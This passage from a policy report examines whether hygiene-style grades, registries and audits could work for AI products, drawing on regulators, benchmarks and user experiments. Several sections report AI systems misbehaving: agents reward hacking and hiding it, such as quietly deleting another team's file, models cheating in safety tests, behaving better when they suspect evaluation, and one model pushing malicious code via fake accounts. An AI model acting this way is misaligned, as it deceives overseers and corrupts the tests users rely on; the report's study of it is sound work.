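| Instrument | What triggers publication | Where a user would meet it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | The provider registers its system | A Commission website | Regulators' findings, and most chatbots |
| AI Office decisions | A breach, binding promises or a closed case | A published decision, reported in the press | Display in the product |
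| Ofcom's orders to notify users | A ruling against the service | Possibly inside the service | Full coverage of chatbots |
| FTC settlements | Usually a deceptive claim | A letter or email to past customers | Anything for new customers |
| California and New York incident reports | A serious incident | A yearly official summary | Company names, in California at least |
| Japan's power to name | A serious infringement of people's rights | The news | A procedure and a lasting record |
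| Chinese notices | A violation not fixed in time, or found in testing | Official notices, then removal from app stores | A grade, and independence from censorship |
| OpenAI's list | The company's own decision | OpenAI's website | An independent judge, and rivals to compare |

Ofcom's power is the closest in form to a restaurant hygiene grade, because it could show people an official finding as they open the app. The EU's power to require warnings on a product might do the same, and would reach more AI products, if regulators decide it works for software. In practice, China is further along. Its regulators name apps by version, threaten them with removal, and make approved services show a number on the product page. An AI registry elsewhere could use those methods without adopting the rules about political content.

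Restaurant hygiene grades come from inspections of every kitchen, but Ofcom, the AI Office and the FTC choose which companies to investigate, often after a complaint or a news story. Users would therefore learn very little from the absence of a notice on a chatbot's opening screen.

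## Tests and audits: can AI products be graded reliably?

A hygiene grade covers one kitchen at one address, but it is less obvious what a grade for an AI product should cover. The same model may answer questions in its maker's own chatbot, in a bank's customer service chat and in a companion app, and it may behave differently in each. Before testing, a regulator has to decide whether it is grading the model, the app, one version of either, or the app in a particular setting.

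### What gets the grade

Grading models would be cheapest, because one round of tests would cover every app built on a model, but the result may not describe any of those apps. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, reported on whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a realistic company network by itself. According to its report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show how the model behaves in public use. Such tests are a sensible way to find out the worst a model could do, but a poor basis for a grade that users see when they open a chatbot.

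A model's behavior in a test also depends on its instructions. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), a forum post, describes a small test in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess, knowing that the test measured its ability. A strong chess program was available on the same computer, and Astra used it in all 20 attempts without disclosing this. Hoang then added a short definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra never used the program in five further attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, but a change from 20 out of 20 to none is unlikely to be luck. Every deployer writes instructions for its app, so two apps built on the same model can deserve different grades.

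An AI agent's test result can also depend on the other agents it works with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. A regulator that tested each agent by itself would have given them good grades.

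AI products change quickly. The five newest models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, are all dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. If AI products were graded only as often as restaurants are inspected, a grade would often describe a product that its maker had already replaced.

For ordinary users, the most useful grade would probably be for the app with its default settings, published with the version and test date. A mode for teenagers needs its own grade. A new model or a substantial change to the app's instructions should cancel the old grade until someone repeats the tests. Grades for models would still help a school or a bank, which chooses a model before it builds anything.

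### How far apart products score

Public tests do find large differences. One of Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the automatic check on a task without properly doing the job. In one case an agent had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The company has run this test on 20 models, including these:

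| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too wide to be due to chance. A single grade for "Claude" or "Gemini" would also mislead, because the rate fell ten percentage points from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

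Small gaps between models' scores are less reliable than large ones. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. If a regulator gave an A to models below 5%, Opus 5.5 could get an A in one round of testing and a B in the next, even if the model hadn't changed.

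Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact, which is closer to what chatbot users encounter. Its rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, so admitting ignorance lowers it. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort, a setting that makes a model reason for longer, and Carbon at high effort. Many people use a lower setting, and the figures might differ there.

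On this measure, a model with a better rate can still give more wrong answers. If one model knows 80 answers out of 100 and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest, it gives 12 wrong answers. If another knows only 40 and guesses wrong on 25% of the rest, it gives 15. The second model has a much better rate, and it may also be more useful to people who know to look up the answer when it says "I don't know", but it tells its users more falsehoods. Whoever sets the grades would have to decide which model counts as safer, and either choice is defensible.

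### Telling a safe product from a lucky one

AI testers can get different results from the same product on different days, just as New York's restaurant inspectors can from the same restaurant. This can happen even if the testers make no mistakes, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

Suppose that a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 2% of conversations about self-harm, and an inspector holds 50 such conversations. The chance of finding nothing wrong is:

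0.98⁵⁰ = 36%

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 2% of conversations and an inspector tests 50. The inspector has a 36% chance of finding no dangerous replies, a 37% chance of finding one, and a 26% chance of finding two or more. If each of these results earned a different grade, the same chatbot could get any of the three. With 500 conversations, the inspector would expect about ten dangerous replies and would almost certainly find at least one. Rarer failures require many more tests. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, an inspector needs about 3,000 conversations with no failures.

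Software can hold 3,000 conversations with a chatbot overnight, far more tests than a health department could run on kitchens, but judging the conversations is harder. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that detecting cheating usually relies on human inspection or another AI model, and that both can be unreliable. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, a flawless chatbot would collect 30 violations in 3,000. NIST, the American standards agency, found cheating by searching old test records with a software tool and had people confirm each case, but it cautions that its figures depend on the tool and may miss cases.

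Efroni's remedy is to plant shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can tell for certain whether the agent took one. This works for coding tasks, but it is much harder to write a test conversation with a lonely fifteen-year-old in which a program could identify a wrong reply with the same certainty.

Agents can also cheat on the tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time (The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). A tester who looks only at the final score would record this cheating as success.

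### Do the published ratings agree?

Several organisations already rate AI companies or products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

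Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three companies' underlying scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. On the American scale that the index uses, a B− starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so Anthropic missed a higher grade by 0.04 and OpenAI by 0.02. The letter grades therefore seem to depend heavily on where the boundaries fall. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seven experts broadly agreed.

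The Future of Life Institute's grades are about how companies conduct themselves. Only nine of the 37 indicators cover current harms, and the rest cover areas such as governance, transparency and plans for extreme risks. Even under current harms, reviewers discussed companies' work for the military. A parent choosing a homework helper would learn little from the nine current-harms grades in the institute's summary, which run from B− to F.

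Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for families, also rates the risk of AI products. Its reviewers test each product, often with accounts set up as a child or teenager, and assign a risk level. In September 2025 it rated Google's Gemini a high risk for children and teenagers, including the versions meant for them. It had already rated Claude, which is for adults, a minimal risk, ChatGPT a moderate one, and Meta AI and the companion app Character.AI unacceptable, as TechCrunch reported in *Google Gemini dubbed 'high risk' for kids and teens* (2025). In January 2026 Common Sense Media described Grok as among the worst chatbots it had assessed.

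| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Common Sense Media, 2025 and January 2026 | Gray Swan, cheating, late 2026 | Artificial Analysis, guessing, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Minimal risk | 4.1% to 14.1% | 50% |
| OpenAI | C | Moderate risk | From 0.8% | 59% |
| Google | C | High risk | 8.0% to 62.8% | 4% and 11% |
| xAI | F | Among the worst | 50.9% | – |

The comparison is rough, because Common Sense Media reviewed older products than the other three sources did and each source measures something different. Still, xAI does badly wherever it has a result. The order of the other three companies depends on the question, and Google is the worst of them on cheating but the best on guessing. Faisal reports a similar reversal within Gray Swan's tracker, where Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions.

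If this pattern held up, it would favour a registry of bad products over a letter grade for every product. Testers with quite different methods may agree on which products are bad enough to list, but the grades would depend heavily on how the regulator weighted each risk.

A product's place on such a list could still depend on how it is used. In November 2025 Common Sense Media, working with a Stanford laboratory, judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support, partly because their answers got worse as conversations went on. Claude's "minimal risk" rating applied to a general product for adults, so the two findings do not conflict, but few people would read past the label to learn this.

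### The kitchen that knows the inspector is there

A restaurant owner can prepare for an inspection that is due, but an AI model may be able to recognise a test while it is under way. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and recent models show a high degree of it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend.

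Anthropic tells Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but the company's own audit suggests that suspecting a test often affects a model's choices. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, the company looked for cases in which the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the forum post that reports these figures, criticises the company for not estimating how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

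Without that estimate, a low failure rate is hard to interpret. In an invented example, a model fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96% of test conversations, the measured rate is:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.4%

For real users, who give the model no reason to suspect a test, the rate would be closer to 10%. Diners get some benefit when an owner improves a kitchen for an inspection, but users gain nothing from a model that behaves well only when tested.

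In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its developer. Newer Claude models behaved better when AISI recreated the situation, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether that was because of better training or because the models noticed the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

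A bad test result is easier to use than a good one. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found its justifications for this belief invalid. The paper advises testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was not real. A regulator that followed this advice could list products that fail but would be slower to certify those that pass, which is another point in favour of a registry.

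Inspectors could make it harder for AI products to recognise that they are being tested by copying the Food Standards Agency's covert auditors, using ordinary accounts and questions modelled on real conversations. They could also examine a sample of real conversations from the company's records, which were not tests. Both methods cost more than a standard test, and the records contain some of the most private things people write.

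### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Since October 2026, some outside testers have worked inside AI companies, with access to such records and to unreleased models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's. It compared them with the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says that it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), these groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

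Five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR published a review of one section of the company's risk report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. But it also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which is blunter than a company would be likely to be about itself. METR had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore knew about the weakness but did not have enough information to judge it.

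Unlike bank examiners, who work for the government, these assessors need an invitation from the companies they review. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that hoping to be invited back could lead them to soften what they write. He also criticises the evaluators' shared standard for independence, because its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers with the companies under review.

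The testers' funding is another difficulty. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the organization's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all donated from their own holdings. Transluce has done no paid evaluations and accepts no funding that gives a donor control over its findings. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but also sells private ones to AI developers. None of this shows that any result is wrong, but other AI companies could doubt that the grades were fair, as restaurants would if a third of the health department's income came from the staff of one chain.

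Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that a model may do well on existing tests because its training taught it to game them. For this kind of risk, a published report that sets out the evidence and the disagreements is probably more honest than a letter grade. Mainly specialists would read it, so any benefit would have to come from how the company responds.

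### When New York made employers publish audits

New York City already requires companies to publish audit results for AI products. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

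Auditors calculate an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies if it posts the figure, so the law relies entirely on publicity and other laws against discrimination.

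Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit results from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor, overrules other conclusions or decides alone, and each employer judges whether it does. A company whose recruiters glance at the score and then decide for themselves can conclude that the law does not apply. When an employer posts nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it uses no tool, uses an exempt one or is breaking the law. Employers with poor ratios also have a reason to decide that they are exempt, much as English cafés with poor ratings leave the sticker off.

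New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did little to check whether companies complied with the city's law on automated hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, reported that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about them to the city's 311 line never reached the department. The department examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases.

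That gap is as bad as any in the restaurant records, even though the violation was only a missing web page. It is easy to check whether a page exists, but the two teams differed because checking compliance also meant working out whether the company needed one, which depended on how its recruiters used the software. An AI registry would have the same weakness if it covered only products that "substantially" influenced a decision or that companies had themselves classified as risky. A rule covering every chatbot open to the public would avoid this problem.

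### What inspectors could check now

Two inspectors could reach the same result more easily on some rules than on others. The table sorts several rules by the work needed to check them, assuming the regulator already knows which products each rule covers.

| Rule | How an inspector would check it | Would two inspectors agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The app displays a notice that the user is talking to a machine | Open the app on each platform and in each language | Almost always |
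| The company has published its procedure for conversations about suicide | Look for the page | Yes on whether it exists, less so on whether it is any good |
| The app has an age check | Sign up as a child | Yes on whether it exists; its accuracy needs many testers of different ages |
| The chatbot admits to being an AI when asked | Ask in many ways, many times | Mostly, if they agree on a tolerated failure rate |
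| The chatbot mentions a crisis line when a user mentions suicide | Run a fixed set of short conversations | Mostly, until companies learn the set |
| The chatbot handles a long conversation with a distressed teenager safely | Run many long conversations and have experts judge them | Not reliably yet |
| The company reports serious incidents on time | Examine internal records | Only with access to the records |
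| The model does not cheat or evade human control | Specialist tests | Only for very large differences |

Asking a chatbot once whether it is human may not be a reliable test, because the answer could depend on how the question is asked. A chatbot might admit to being a machine when somebody types the question in English but deny it over the phone in another language. In June 2026 AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark built on the ways real users ask this question, in five languages and in both text and speech. A regulator could set the number of attempts and the tolerated failure rate in advance, which would give companies a clear target and let them repeat the test themselves.

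Grades would be most useful for harmful advice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety test as a check of whether the model did the right thing with a given input, including an innocent question about a drug dose. The right answer to that question depends on who is asking and why, and doctors might disagree about it. Inspectors could still agree on extreme cases, such as a reply that encourages suicide or recommends a lethal dose. Listing only confirmed cases of that kind, and publishing the conversations, would require much less judgment than assigning a score.

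A regulator that started with the rules on notices and age checks would quickly learn whether companies follow them. It could also test whether breaking these rules is a sign of a dangerous product. It could draw a random sample of apps, check the simple rules on all of them, and pay experts to run the long conversations without knowing which apps had passed. If the apps without a notice also gave worse answers in a crisis, the simple check would be a useful warning to users. If they did not, the regulator would have to tell the public that the registry records only broken rules.

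## Experiments and surveys with AI users: do they notice and heed ratings?

No known study has measured whether users were harmed less after a government required AI products to carry a public rating. The laws described so far do not require one, so researchers have had no such requirement to study. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people read about an invented AI system, choose between simulated ones, or chat with a real model that displays a warning. Most of these experiments record what people say they would do, which often differs from what they do when a choice has real consequences.

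### Certificates that people say they trust

In an early test of labels for AI, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland whose mix of ages and genders matched the country's population. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system. The researchers then showed them a real certificate, the Digital Trust Label, which requires an audit against 35 criteria, and asked them to rate the same systems again as if the systems had earned it.

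Average trust in the high-stakes systems rose from 49 to 58, and willingness to use them rose from 53 to 61. Ratings of the low-stakes systems rose less, with trust going from 67 to 73. But there was no comparison group that rated the systems twice without a label. Before the second rating, the survey also asked whether a label would make people more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71% said yes. Some of the rise may come from people staying consistent with that answer.

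*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) fixed the main weakness by comparing separate groups. In its first two experiments, with 128 and 232 people recruited mostly through social media, a certificate raised people's intention to use a fictional hiring system by 1.1 and 2.2 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, with 846 people chosen to resemble the British population, the gain was smaller, at about 0.6 points.

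The third experiment also tested whether a certificate on one system affects how people rate a competing system without one. Each participant rated two systems in turn. In one group, only the first system had a certificate, and in the other, neither did.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | First system, certified | First system, not certified | Second system, after a certified one | Second system, after an uncertified one |
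|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Intention to use it | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The certificate raised the intention to use the certified system by 0.64 points and lowered the intention to use its rival by 0.29. So nearly a third of the certified system's advantage came from people thinking less of the rival, though they had learned nothing bad about it. If a regulator took a year to assess every company, those assessed last would be at a disadvantage while they waited.

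Other experiments found almost no effect. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, report that seals on AI systems generally did not change people's trust, except among those who already trusted the issuing institution. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some read that an agency had certified the adviser, and others that it had been mathematically proven to respect their preferences. Neither assurance had much effect on trust or on how much money people invested, though the assurance did affect how well they felt they understood the adviser. Learning that the investment had succeeded or failed changed their opinion of the adviser far more.

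*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses one possible explanation for the mixed results, a "trust tipping point", where a label helps a moderately trusted system but does little for one that people already trust a lot or hardly at all. The Swiss results fit this loosely, since the systems that started near the middle of the scale gained most. De Almeida and colleagues found no such difference between high and low stakes. A simpler possibility is that their experiments explained the certificate at length just before asking about trust, whereas a user who sees a small badge while installing an app gets no such explanation.

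### Choosing with money at stake

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) turned Akerlof's market for lemons into a game. Each of 330 paid online participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a skin lesion looked cancerous. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned extra for every right answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, the lemons, 15%. The pool of systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

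Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others could look up an accuracy score from testing. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, which did well in tests and badly in use. From these numbers one can work out how often a participant should expect a right answer:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Picking a system at random | Picking one with a high score |
|---|---|---|
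| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

With six lemons, for example, six systems have high scores and two of those are lemons, so people who use a high scorer get an average of (4 × 90% + 2 × 15%) ÷ 6 = 65% right. People doing these tasks alone get about 55% right, judging by earlier studies. With six lemons, then, picking a system without scores is worse than working alone, but picking a high scorer is better, even though the scores are imperfect. With nine lemons, even the high scorers are worse than no help.

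Participants behaved roughly as this predicts. Those who could see the scores mostly avoided the low scorers and earned more when there were three or six lemons, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. With nine lemons, they gained less and read the scores less well. The scores changed which systems people picked but not how often they used one, so participants switched products rather than giving up on AI.

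Another 30 participants could delegate decisions to nine lemons or one good system, and had enough information to identify the good one every time. They avoided the lemons but delegated only about 58% of their decisions, and earned roughly 20% less than if they had always delegated to the good system.

This is the best evidence that people can use a rating of AI products, but the conditions were about as favourable as possible. Participants saw the systems side by side, could switch freely, and learned at once whether each answer was right, which chatbot users often do not find out. The sellers were simulated, so the game could not test whether companies would improve their systems.

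### What people would pay

A safer assistant might cost more, refuse more requests or answer more slowly. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) measured what people would pay for privacy, which is related to safety but not the same. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each chose six times between two hypothetical plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, whether people at the company read conversations, whether it trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

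The dollar value of a feature in such choices is its effect divided by the effect of a one-dollar price increase. A promise that no human would read the conversations raised the chance of choosing a plan by 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar a month lowered it by slightly more than one point, so the promise was worth about $11.20 a month. Answers without sponsored content were worth $6.46 and a ban on training $2.97.

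Respondents' habits suggest a weaker commitment to privacy. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who knew used about 0.34 more of five protective tools, such as temporary chats, than those who did not. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools. Zou concludes that the obstacle is a lack of information, not indifference, which would mean a grade could help. But people who already protect themselves may be more likely to look up the policy, which could also explain the link.

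A regulator that wants to inspect real conversations has a problem, because these users would pay more to prevent that ($11.20) than anything else. The regulator could ask for volunteers, though their conversations might be unusually tame.

A grade might also have to compete with users' own experience of an assistant. In Zou's survey, 76% of Claude users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. The survey doesn't show whether using Claude made people trust it or whether people who already trusted it were more likely to use it.

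### Warnings inside the chat

Users don't have to look up a rating if a notice appears on their screen. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such notices on 2,610 people and published their analysis plan in advance. Each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot that was built on GPT-4o, an older model, and instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. Earlier experiments had shown that this kind of flattery makes people less willing to repair a relationship.

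One group saw no banner. The second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human" throughout the conversation. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Participants may well have known already that they were talking to a machine, so the result is weak evidence about people who mistake an AI for a human. But it suggests that a missing "I am an AI" notice, the easiest violation for inspectors to check, may often matter little to users' safety.

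The stronger banners did change opinions of the chatbot slightly. People trusted it less, thought it less objective and were less inclined to use it again, by between 0.11 and 0.18 of a standard deviation. But people who had read the warnings were about as convinced as everyone else that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues decided beforehand that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. The results mostly rule out a larger effect on willingness to make amends. However, the stronger warnings could have reduced people's feeling of being in the right by as much as 0.2 standard deviations, so a small benefit is still possible. The warnings might also help by making people less likely to return, though the experiment recorded only whether they said they would return.

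A label's wording seems to matter more than its presence. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews labels on AI-generated social media content and reports that labels that only identified a post as AI-made hardly changed whether people intended to engage with it. Labels that described the harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. A chatbot's notice should probably name the failure ("gave unsafe advice about overdoses in official tests") rather than make general statements about AI.

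In the same review, news readers preferred detailed disclosures about the use of AI, but these reduced reported trust and subscriptions, though they also prompted more people to check the sources. In 13 other experiments, disclosing the use of AI lowered trust in whoever disclosed it, even when disclosure was compulsory. A company that expects to lose trust will resist a notice even if its product is safe.

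Nobody knows how quickly people would stop noticing a permanent banner. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only a single conversation. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that users learn to skip standard disclaimers, and that some trust the system more because they read "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty. This is plausible, and one participant said almost exactly that. But the study had only 52 participants, and its measure barely detected whether a disclaimer was present. Asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them, people gave an average of 3.12 out of 5 when there was none and between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was one.

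A notice could also help users check an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. A grade may work like the explanations, making people trust the chatbot's answers more even when they are wrong.

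### Privacy labels in app stores

Privacy labels, which are short standard summaries of the data an app collects, are the closest thing to a restaurant hygiene grade that most phone users have seen. According to *Matcha* (2024), Apple introduced them in its App Store in December 2020 and Google followed in May 2022. *Ask the Experts* (2020) cites laboratory research in which people found information faster and more accurately in privacy labels than in ordinary privacy policies.

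The labels in the app stores have been less reliable, because app developers fill them in themselves. *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) cites a journalist who compared several Apple labels with the data the apps sent and found inaccuracies. Some developers find the categories confusing, so not every error is deliberate. Labels also go out of date.

*Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) found that most of the growth in privacy labels came from new apps, which had to have one, and not from older apps whose developers added one voluntarily. A regulator that graded only new chatbots would similarly miss the older ones, including those with the most users.

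Apple also put the label far down an app's page, where people may not see it before installing the app, and gave them no way to compare two apps. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) makes both criticisms and adds a more serious one, that Apple does not vet the labels even though earlier research found that users assume somebody has. Users would sooner believe they had misunderstood a label than that it was wrong. The European database of AI systems also relies on what providers declare, so it could mislead its readers in the same way.

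Research on these labels has focused on their accuracy and uptake. It remains unclear how many people read them or whether they change which apps people download, so the largest existing experiment in point-of-use display for software provides little evidence of how users respond.

### What people conclude from a grade, or from none

People can misread an AI certificate much as some English diners misread hygiene ratings. The Digital Trust Label covers security, data protection, service reliability and fair treatment of users, but does not certify that a system's answers are correct. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed this and warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 said "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. In the larger survey, 81% preferred an AI with the label, but only 55% thought it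 addressed their concerns.

So people may want a certificate without knowing what it certifies. None of these experiments measured how many of a certified chatbot's mistakes people caught, which would be the most direct test of false reassurance. A regulator could run such a test cheaply before choosing a design for the grade, and could include a version labelled "this grade does not cover whether answers are true".

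People can also distrust seals and labels. In an online experiment with 757 people, *Why So Skeptical* found that those who were sceptical of a website's seal trusted its owner less and felt less protected. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-made images, found that users' trust in labels is fragile once some images are mislabelled.

A missing grade is harder to study, because researchers have to leave the space blank and see who notices. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that the second system had no certificate, so they measured how people react to that fact, not whether they would have noticed it themselves. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) raises the possibility that once some social media posts carry an AI label, people will put more trust in false posts without one.

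A registry of non-compliance depends heavily on how users interpret a product's absence, since nearly every product would be absent from it. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 companion apps are unsafe, and a regulator with a small budget tests 100 chosen at random. It finds 20 unsafe apps and lists them. Of the 980 unlisted apps, 180 are still unsafe, or about 18%, compared with 20% of all apps before testing. A parent who assumes an unlisted app is safe has learned almost nothing but may supervise the child less. The regulator could reduce this risk by also listing the 80 apps that passed, with the test date and the version tested.

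## Usage data and cases: which users can leave a failing AI product

In the experiment based on the market for lemons, participants could switch freely to a better AI system, and most did when they could see the scores. Outside the laboratory, leaving is harder, and some people never chose the product. Diners in Los Angeles had several advantages that AI users often lack.

| What helps someone act on a bad grade | A diner in Los Angeles | An AI user |
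|---|---|---|
| A visible sign | A card by the door on every visit | No official sign, and little reason to reopen an app's store page |
| Alternatives | About 20,000 restaurants | A handful of leading assistants, and many small apps that may share a model |
| A low cost of leaving | A short walk | Nothing for some people, months of stored conversations for others |
| Harm that falls on the chooser | Nearly always | Often, but sometimes it falls on a job applicant or a person in a faked picture |
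| A product that stays the same | Roughly, between inspections | The company can replace the model overnight |

The sign is the easiest of these for a law to supply. But diners choose a restaurant at every meal, while most people open the same chatbot out of habit, so the sign would have to be on the chatbot's opening screen to reach them.

Users have fewer choices than the number of apps suggests. A parent who moves a teenager from one companion app to another may get the same model with a different avatar. China requires apps to show which approved model they use, but users elsewhere often cannot find this out, so a published grade for the model would not help them.

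### Second assistants, memory and defaults

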